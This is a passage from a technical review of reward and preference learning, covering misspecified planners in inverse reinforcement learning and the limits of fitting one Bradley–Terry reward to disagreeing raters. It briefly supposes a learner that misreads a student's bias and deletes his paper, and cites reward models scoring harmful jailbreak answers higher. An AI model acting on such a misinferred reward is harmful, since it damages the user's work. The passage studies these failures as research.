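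The third experiment is the closest to the case of repeated lapses. Fifty people saw three trips, two that ended at the doughnut shop and one on which the walker took the detour to the cafe. The learner gave a 59 percent probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54 percent of the people agreed. A learner without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the trip to the cafe as noise. The 59 percent figure rose when Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy behavior.

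The agreement is weaker evidence than the reported margin suggests. Evans and colleagues give a 95 percent margin of 7 points for the human figure, but if each of the 50 people gave one answer, 7 points is one standard error and the margin should be about 14. The true figure could easily be below half. The experiment still shows that many people don't simply count visits, since about half chose the option the walker had picked less often.

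Agreement with human judges shows that the learner shares some of the assumptions people use to interpret each other. It can't show that the learner is right about the walker, because the walker is invented. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs other standards.

One of these assumptions is that the undiscounted utilities, 14 and 6 in the example, reflect what the woman really wants. At the door she prefers the doughnut, and nothing in her behavior shows that this preference is less genuine than the one she had at the start. The sophisticated walker's detour gives a better reason to side with the earlier preference, because she takes it to protect that preference. Someone who only ever lapses gives no such sign, so a learner that sends her the vegetarian meal relies on the modeler's view of temptation.

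Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline and expects it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. A learner that explains all his behavior by hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the paper so that he can write it again.

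### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how wrong an assumed planner can be before it leads to a wrong reward. Let f be the planner that the learner assumes and g the person's actual planner. The learner has unlimited data, so it sees the policy g(R\*) that results from the true reward R\*, and it looks for a reward R that satisfies f(R) = g(R\*). The assumption f tolerates g (they say it is "robust to misspecification" with g) if all of the following hold:

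- f and g are different.
- If the person really followed f, any reward that fitted her behavior would be equivalent to the true one.
- Any policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce from some reward.
- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The last condition means that the learner infers a reward equivalent to R\* even though its assumption is false. Skalse and Abate consider two rewards equivalent in a weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

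| Assumed planner | Planners tolerated in the weaker sense | Planners tolerated in the stronger sense |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only those with a different weight on entropy |
| Boltzmann rationality | All that give every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | Only those with a different β |

The assumption of optimality is fragile because it does not allow for slips. The learner therefore treats every action the person takes as one of the best available. If she picks coffee on one afternoon in a million and tea on the rest, the learner infers that coffee is as good as tea.

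Under maximum causal entropy, the person maximizes her reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with two train routes, one direct and one with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works. A person who knows she makes mistakes may usually take the direct train, though a perfect planner would take the route with changes. A Boltzmann-rational person evaluates each route as if she will make no mistakes later, so she takes the route with changes more often. Assuming Boltzmann rationality can therefore lead to wrong inferences about the rewards of a person who maximizes causal entropy.

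A Boltzmann learner can still rank actions correctly when the person's error rate is constant. Suppose a person has two actions in every situation and takes the better one 70 percent of the time, whatever is at stake. The learner wrongly infers the same gap of 0.85 between the actions in every situation, but it is right about which action is better. The noise model changed the ranking of three options in the earlier example because the third condition failed there. Each option had one utility for all the questions, and no Bradley–Terry utilities could match the frequencies.

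If the woman walks past the doughnut shop seven times in ten, the Boltzmann learner correctly infers that walking on is better, whatever causes the lapses. If she goes in seven times in ten, it infers the opposite, and more data only strengthens the error. In the weaker sense, the theorem means that the Boltzmann learner treats a person's most frequent action in each situation as the best one, and is right whenever that is true. This is an advantage over assuming optimality, but the learner still mistakes habitual errors for preferences.

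### Wrong discount factors

Skalse and Abate (2023) also prove that none of the three standard assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of where actions lead. This is because the deposits described in the section on the theorem cancel at only one discount factor. In the kitchen example, a person gains γΦ points when she enters and loses Φ when she leaves a moment later. Discounted to the time she enters, that loss is γΦ, so it cancels the gain.

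If the learner assumes a discount factor γ₁ and the true one is γ₂, a short visit to the kitchen is worth an extra

γ₁Φ − γ₂Φ = (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ

With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a Φ of 1,000, the visit gains 10 points only because the factors differ. The data don't limit the size of Φ, so a reward can fit the person's behavior perfectly under the assumed discount factor and still lead to the wrong actions under the true one.

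In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that assuming a discount factor close to the true one would lead to a reward similar to the true one. They left the question open because their definition only classified two rewards as equivalent or not. In the 2024 article, they measure the distance between two rewards based on how much a person could lose if a system optimized one instead of the other. They find that even a mild error in the discount factor, or in where actions lead, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

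A modeler can avoid some of these problems by ruling out most rewards in advance. For instance, if only one step in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. With two restaurants, the discount factor can matter again, because it can determine whether a better meal is worth a longer walk.

The 2024 article shows that even when the assumed planner is correct, the inferred reward is guaranteed to work only in the environment where the system learned it. An assistant usually changes that environment, for example by letting a woman have lunch delivered so that she no longer has to walk past a doughnut shop.

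### How far a small error can move the reward

Hong and colleagues ask a similar question about small errors in general. They measure the error in the assumed planner by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and assumed probabilities of each action, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameter values.

Their first result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as turning a dial. For any data set and any assumed planner, there is a true planner that differs from the assumed one by as little as you like in every situation, but whose reward differs from the inferred one by a squared distance of more than half the largest possible.

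In their example, a person picks a setting between 0 and 1, and a single parameter describes whether she likes low or high settings. If she likes low settings, she also overrates settings in a range around 1 that is so narrow that this hardly changes her overall behavior. But a learner whose only observation falls inside that range infers that she likes high settings.

Hong and colleagues rightly consider this contrived, because the quirk has to affect exactly the choices the learner happens to observe. If the learner observed more of her choices, most of them would be low settings.

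Their second result gives a limit on the damage. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a curve that bends downward everywhere, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameter changes. With unlimited data, the limit has a short proof that needs this only for the assumed planner. Let D(θ) be the divergence between the person's actual behavior and the assumed planner's behavior when the reward parameter is θ. Fitting picks the value θ̂ that makes D smallest. Because of the bend, the true value θ\* satisfies

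D(θ\*) ≥ D(θ̂) + (c/2)·(θ\* − θ̂)²

Since D(θ̂) can't be negative, it follows that

(θ\* − θ̂)² ≤ (2/c)·D(θ\*)

A small error in the planner then means a small error in the reward, as long as c isn't tiny. For a Boltzmann choice between two drinks with a β of 1, the bend is p(1 − p), where p is the choice probability. Suppose the planner error is 0.01, which is roughly the error from assuming a choice probability of 63 percent when the true probability is 70 percent. If the modeler can rule out choice probabilities above 70 percent, c is 0.21 and the inferred utility gap is off by at most 0.31. If probabilities up to 99 percent are possible, c is 0.0099 and the gap could be off by 1.42. The error assumption again matters most for near-certain choices.

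The condition can fail even in simple environments. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best first step if a certain reward is low or high, but not if it is in between. A step up could therefore mean the reward is low or high. The deposits in the kitchen are an extreme case, because changing their size doesn't change behavior at all. The curve is flat, so c is zero and there is no limit on the error.

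This explains why Hong and colleagues find small errors in the discount factor fairly harmless while Skalse and Abate find them dangerous. Hong and colleagues infer only one number in their experiments, such as the reward for reaching a goal, and assume that one value fits best. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They object that there is rarely a single best fit, and that rewards with similar parameters can lead to very different behavior. These objections are strong when a learner starts with few assumptions about what people want, but weaker when it has only one unknown number to find.

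The limits that Hong and colleagues derive for particular biases are also very loose. With five actions, a highest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula guarantees only that the planner error is below 500, although an error of 0.01 already corresponds to a visible difference in behavior. Their experiments are better evidence. In one set, simulated walkers crossed a grid toward a goal worth 3 and could stop early at a nearer place worth 1. Short-sighted walkers stopped early too often, and the error in the inferred value of the goal grew without any sudden jump as they became more short-sighted.

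Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. As Hong and colleagues gradually replaced an almost optimal planner with the imitated policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily. Only the steady improvement is informative, because the inference had to be right once the assumed planner was identical to the one that produced the data. A modeler who doesn't know the true planner can't adjust the assumed one directly toward it in this way.

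### Learning the planner from data

Instead of choosing a planner, a learner could try to infer both the planner and the reward from the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would work. They first assume that the person plans the same way in similar environments, but this doesn't rule out the reversed planner and reward. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows her reward in some of the tasks.

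They tested these ideas on 12 kinds of simulated walkers in 14-by-14 grids, each with seven reward squares. Some walkers were naive or sophisticated discounters, some were short-sighted, and some misjudged risks. Half of the kinds also had Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner. When some rewards were known, the learner trained the network on 7,000 tasks with those rewards and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When the learner instead assumed that the walkers were near-optimal, it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

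The table shows how much of the possible reward a system would earn if it acted on the inferred rewards. The last column shows how well each learner predicted the moves of an optimal walker after the walls had changed.

| Learner | Reward earned, average of all walkers | Reward earned, optimal walker | Moves predicted, optimal walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67% | 87% | 61% |
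| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network, learns planner starting from optimality | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Network, learns planner from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimality | 72% | 98% | 26% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but using a network lowered the reward. For an optimal walker, an exact calculation earned 98 percent of the possible reward, while none of the networks earned more than 89 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Better networks might reduce this loss, as the researchers expected, but the method would still need the extra assumptions.

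The learner that started from scratch predicted the walker's moves better than any of the others, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation was the best at inferring the rewards but the worst at predicting moves, partly because several moves are often equally good and a learner can't predict which one the walker will take. A modeler who chose between these learners by how well they predict behavior would pick the one whose inferred rewards were least accurate.

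Of the two further assumptions, known rewards were more useful for temptation than near-optimality. For naive discounters with Boltzmann noise, the learner with known rewards earned 98.5 percent of the possible reward. The learner that assumed near-optimality earned 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent from assuming only Boltzmann rationality. This makes sense because a person who regularly gives in to temptation isn't close to optimal, and a learner that assumes she is will tend to explain her lapses as preferences.

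Known rewards have to come from outside the data, though. A researcher could pay the woman to reach certain places, watch how she plans her route, and use what he learns to interpret her walks to lunch. That would work only if she plans for money the same way she plans around doughnuts. Shah and colleagues call their first assumption strong because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

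## Fitting one reward to chatbot ratings from people who disagree

The learners in the previous section learned from one person at a time. Chatbots are trained on comparisons from many people, who often disagree, and developers usually fit a single reward to all the comparisons.

Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these picks to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a number, its reward. The Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in reward as the utility gap, gives the probability of each pick, and the developer adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers with a high reward, while limiting how far it can drift from the original model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

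The size of the reward gaps matters as well as the ranking. Training with the usual penalty for drifting from the original chatbot multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e^(g/λ), where g is the reward gap and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the original chatbot gives A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 in A's favor raises A's share to 98 percent.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

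Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40 prefer B by 10 units, and nobody errs. A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A ahead by 0.41. This would be right for a group of people who all mildly prefer A and sometimes pick B by mistake, but nobody in this group is like that. On average, B is better by

(40 × 10 − 60 × 1) / 100 = 3.4

This figure depends on the further assumption that one person's units can be compared with another's. If the modeler rescaled everyone's utilities so that each person's preferred answer led by 1, A would be ahead by 0.2 on average. People's comparisons between answers don't determine which scale is right.

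*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more realistic case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. This makes its answers slightly better for most users but much worse for students who need the grants to afford college.

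The fit would do better if the raters made mistakes. Suppose each rater errs according to a logistic curve with a β of 1. The 60 who prefer A by 1 unit then pick it only 73 percent of the time, while the 40 who prefer B by 10 units almost never pick A. A wins 44 percent of the comparisons, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.25. People with weak preferences make more mistakes, so their picks partly cancel out. Errors therefore carry some information about how strong the preferences are, which is missing when nobody errs.

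### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what day it is, or which instructions the rater followed. Error also counts, because it can be treated as a random amount added to each utility, as in Thurstone's model. A rater who prefers A but picks B by mistake therefore has the same effect on the reward model as one who picks B because they prefer it.

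If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry reward ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. This extends the ranking by total wins from one person's choices to a whole population. The proof uses the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Suppose A has more actual wins than B but no higher reward. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against any other answer and wins at most half of their direct comparisons. A's predicted wins therefore can't exceed B's, which contradicts A having more actual wins.

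They also give an example in which the set of answers changes the ranking. Nobody errs, and the raters have these utilities:

| Share of raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Answer A has the highest average utility, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. It also beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. If raters compare only A and B, the reward model ranks A first. If they also compare both with C, B ranks first, because it beats C 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for A. The fitted rewards are then 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. Each additional answer like C would increase B's lead, so the ranking of two good answers can depend on how many poor ones the developer includes.

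Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, A's supporters could put A back in first place by claiming to prefer C to B. Just over 10 percent of all raters would have to do this.

A Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, so a rater who cares intensely about one answer gets little extra influence. This limit on influence hurts the students who need Pell Grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

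Comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average utility, however they are analyzed. Suppose half of the raters prefer B to A by 3 units and the other half prefer A by 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In another population, half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, so A is better by 1. Both populations split 50–50, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. The fitted ranking matches average utility if the hidden context adds random variation to every answer's utility independently and from the same distribution. This may be roughly true of lapses in attention, but not of information that only some people need.

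### Mixing helpful and harmless labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effects of hidden context on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful answer in others. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

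| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of utilities, scored by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their proposed remedy, a model that gives each answer a distribution of utilities instead of a single number and scores it by the distribution's first percentile. Answers that are good by one standard and bad by the other get a wide distribution and so a low score. Another version reduced the figure to 20.3 percent using a Thurstone model with a separate variance for each answer, like the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models' choices.

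The researchers had to create some of the hidden context themselves, because the prompts for the two kinds of labels in the original data were so different that a reward model could predict which standard applied. They had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. Even when GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63 percent of the time. The experiment is good evidence that mixing standards can make a reward model favor harmful answers when the prompt doesn't reveal the standard. It is weaker evidence about the original dataset, and the researchers didn't train chatbots on these rewards.

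### How much average utility a single reward can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far a trained chatbot can fall short of the best average utility. It assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that every rater errs according to Bradley–Terry with the same β, and that data are unlimited. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 5 means that users could get, on average, as little as a fifth of the best achievable utility.

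If each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The distortion of a single Bradley–Terry reward is at most the square of this if nothing limits how far the chatbot can drift.

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a Bradley–Terry reward |
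|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable, because fewer errors provide less evidence of how strong their preferences are. If nobody errs, the possible loss has no limit, because the 60 raters who prefer A would choose it every time even if they were almost indifferent.

An example based on the proof shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose β is 10. For 4.8 percent of users, one special answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. For everyone else, the special answer is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.01. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair, so it's impossible to tell from the comparisons which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other answer. The few users who value the special answer already pick it almost every time,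 where the logistic curve flattens out, so the strength of their preference can't make up for their small numbers.

Limiting drift can make the loss much larger. In another example adapted from the paper, β is again 10 and there are three answers, X, Y and Z. For 999 users in 1,000, Z is worth 1, X is worth 0.1 and Y is worth nothing. For the remaining user, Y is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. Raters prefer X to Y 73 percent of the time. Both almost always lose to Z, but Y beats Z about 10 times in 10,000 and X only about 6 times, because the one user who values Y almost always chooses it over Z. If Z appears in the data thousands of times as often as X or Y, these rare wins give Y a higher reward than X.

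This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give Z. But if the original model almost never produces Z, the limit on drift restricts the chatbot to X and Y, and it learns to give Y, which has about a hundredth of X's average utility. The example depends on raters mostly comparing answers that the original model would almost never give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the original model generates the answers for comparison.

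They also analyze an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion never exceeds the formula above, even with a limit on drift and regardless of which pairs the raters compare, so it has the best possible guarantee in this setting. But it can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain, so with the 60 and 40 error-free raters it would also choose A.

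Similar concerns apply to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' picks. It compares new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Gölz and colleagues show that for some uneven ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the top-ranked chatbot could be worse for the average user than another chatbot by any factor, however large.

These limits all describe worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. They also depend on every rater having the same β, which makes utilities comparable across raters because everyone's preferences are measured against the same amount of noise.

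### Reward received or regret

Raters sometimes compare short clips of behavior, such as a robot's movements, rather than complete answers. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) consider that raters may be judging either the reward received during the clip or regret, which is how far the behavior fell short of the best possible behavior from the same starting point.

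An invented example shows how much it can matter whether a rater judges by reward received or by regret. A robot has to reach a door, and every step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it starts far away and takes a step toward the door. In the other it starts next to the door and takes a step away. Both clips have a reward of −1, so a rater who judges by reward received picks each one half the time. The regret is 0 for the step toward the door and 2 for the step away, because the robot has wasted a step and must retrace it. With a β of 1, a rater who judges by regret picks the step toward the door 88 percent of the time.

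A learner that assumes raters judge reward received would explain this 88 percent by giving steps toward the door a reward 2 points higher than steps away. Only the difference affects the comparison, so the learner could give 2 points for a step toward the door and 0 for a step away. The robot could then walk back and forth forever, collecting 2 points every other step. A learner that assumes raters judge regret can explain the same data with a cost of 1 point per step, and the robot then goes straight to the door.

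The interpretations agree when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt, because the best possible answer is the same for both. They can differ when raters compare parts of a longer task, such as single steps by an AI agent.

### Learning the curve from the data

A developer who doubts the logistic curve could try to learn the link function from the comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes only that people are more likely to prefer an answer the more its reward exceeds the other answer's, and that the same curve applies to every prompt and pair.

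The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed budget for drifting from the original model. Finding it requires only the ratios between the reward gaps, not the full reward function. Adding a constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the best policy. Doubling all rewards doesn't change it either, because the budget determines how far the chatbot can move toward the better answers.

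With only two answers per prompt, the data don't determine these ratios. The developer could stretch the large gaps, shrink the small ones and fit the data just as well with a different curve. With three answers, A, B and C, the A–C gap must equal the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70 percent of the time, B to C 70 percent and A to C 90 percent. If one curve applies to all three pairs, the A–B and B–C gaps are equal, so a frequency of 90 percent corresponds to twice the gap of a frequency of 70 percent, whatever the curve's shape. The logistic curve predicts 84 percent for A over C and the normal curve predicts 85, so with enough data the developer could rule out both.

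More answers extend this scale in the same way. If raters also prefer C to D 70 percent of the time, how often they choose A over D gives the frequency for a gap three times as large. Answers that are closer together give the frequencies for fractions of a gap.

Kallus's general proof follows the same idea. Suppose a fitted model reproduces all the choice probabilities, and let m be the function that converts its gaps into the true gaps. Since both kinds of gaps add up,

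m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v)

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only nondecreasing solutions multiply u by a constant, so the fitted gaps are correct except for their unit. The proof requires that the answers vary enough that gaps of every size in the model's range can be combined with arbitrarily small ones.

Kallus develops three methods based on this result. The first fits the policy and its best-fitting increasing curve together. The second estimates the curve by smoothing the share of picks across pairs with similar gaps. Instead of estimating the curve, the third compares pairs with other pairs, so that larger gaps go with more favorable picks.

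He tested them in simulations with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons. The curve was an average of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other right by s. At the largest shift, 1.5, a gap of 0.5 produces a majority of only 51 percent, while a gap of 2.5 produces 99 percent. This shape could arise in practice, because a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first would produce it when averaged over both orders.

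DPO and the other methods all did well when the shift s was zero and the curve was logistic, but DPO's results got worse as s increased. The smoothing method did best at every shift. Fitting the best increasing curve gave steadier results than DPO but did less well than smoothing. Comparing pairs with pairs helped only when the shift was small, because the practical version of this method reintroduces a logistic formula.

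Kallus then tuned a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on comparisons of its answers to 5,000 prompts. The pattern was similar, although the smoothing and curve-fitting methods were less stable. He ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. An existing reward model supplied the rewards and the artificial curve turned those rewards into picks, so no human raters took part. The experiments suggest that these methods can work with an unfamiliar curve, but they can't show whether real raters share a curve.

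### Using only the direction of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't need the size of the gaps. It makes a small random change to the system's policy, has raters compare the behavior of the old and new versions many times, and takes a majority vote. If the new version wins, the method moves the policy in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. This works with any symmetric, increasing link function that is smooth and has a positive slope at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer improve it much, though a very different policy might still be better. They also report experiments that support the method's robustness to a wrong link function. Unlike Kallus's methods, theirs needs new comparisons at every step.

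Majority votes can cause errors in this method too. Suppose the old version always earns 10 points, while the new one has a 60 percent chance of earning 11 points and otherwise earns none. If accurate raters compare single results, the new version wins the vote, although its average is 3.4 points lower. Zhang and Ying therefore let raters compare batches of results, because the average of a large batch is close to the true average. They acknowledge that people may not be able to judge such averages accurately.

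### Conflicts within one rater

One person's priorities can conflict much as different people's preferences do. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider someone who helps design a rule for whom to save from a runaway trolley. She wants to save as many people as possible, but also to protect her family. She may be unable to decide between saving 1,000 strangers and saving her mother, while she doesn't care whether an old sandwich or a plastic bag is spared. If a questionnaire forces her to answer, she may pick at random in both cases, and a model that represents each comparison with a single utility gap will infer indifference from both.

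Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve their indecision in ways that the learner's model doesn't account for, such as always following one priority or picking at random. The learner lost a lot of accuracy on some measures and little on others. It needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided. This suggests adding an "undecided" button to chatbot ratings, which would be easier than finding the right curve to model forced answers.

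Some priorities concern the whole pattern of answers. For example, a rater may want a chatbot to be equally critical of all political parties, and no choice between two answers to one prompt can show this. Flanigan and Si find that such comparisons can't reveal the strongest of these priorities, even if the modeler knows they might exist.

### One curve for every pair and every rater

Kallus and Zhang and Ying make weaker assumptions than Bradley–Terry, but they still assume one increasing curve for all pairs and all raters. The 60 and 40 raters violate this assumption if the reward is supposed to be average utility. B then leads A by 3.4, but raters pick B only 40 percent of the time. The curve would have to give a lead of 3.4 a probability of 40 percent and a lead of −3.4 a probability of 60 percent, which is impossible for an increasing curve. Any method that fits such a curve to these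 comparisons will give A the higher reward, and more data will only make the result look more certain.

The assumption can also fail when all raters have the same tastes. Suppose careful raters with a β of 2 judge medical answers, while hurried raters with a β of 0.5 judge poems. If the better response is worth 1 unit more, the careful raters pick it 88 percent of the time and the hurried ones 62 percent. Fitting a single logistic curve to both makes the medical gap look four times as large as the poetry gap. The ranking within each prompt is still right, but the chatbot will use too much of its drift budget on medicine and improve its poems too little.

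Kallus also discusses a weaker assumption, under which the curve can differ from pair to pair as long as two answers with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. The comparisons then show which answer has the higher reward, but usually not by how much. Knowing only which is higher is generally not enough to find the best policy within a drift budget.

Developers may gain more from collecting different data than from improving the curve. They could record which rater made each comparison. If each rater compares the same answers many times and follows Bradley–Terry, developers can then estimate each person's utilities separately, but they still need an assumption to put different people on a common scale. Raters could also score answers with numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward to everyone's utilities by least squares gives average utility,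 which would correctly put B ahead by 3.4. This works only if the raters' scores are their true utilities on a common scale, and anyone who wants more influence has a reason to exaggerate.
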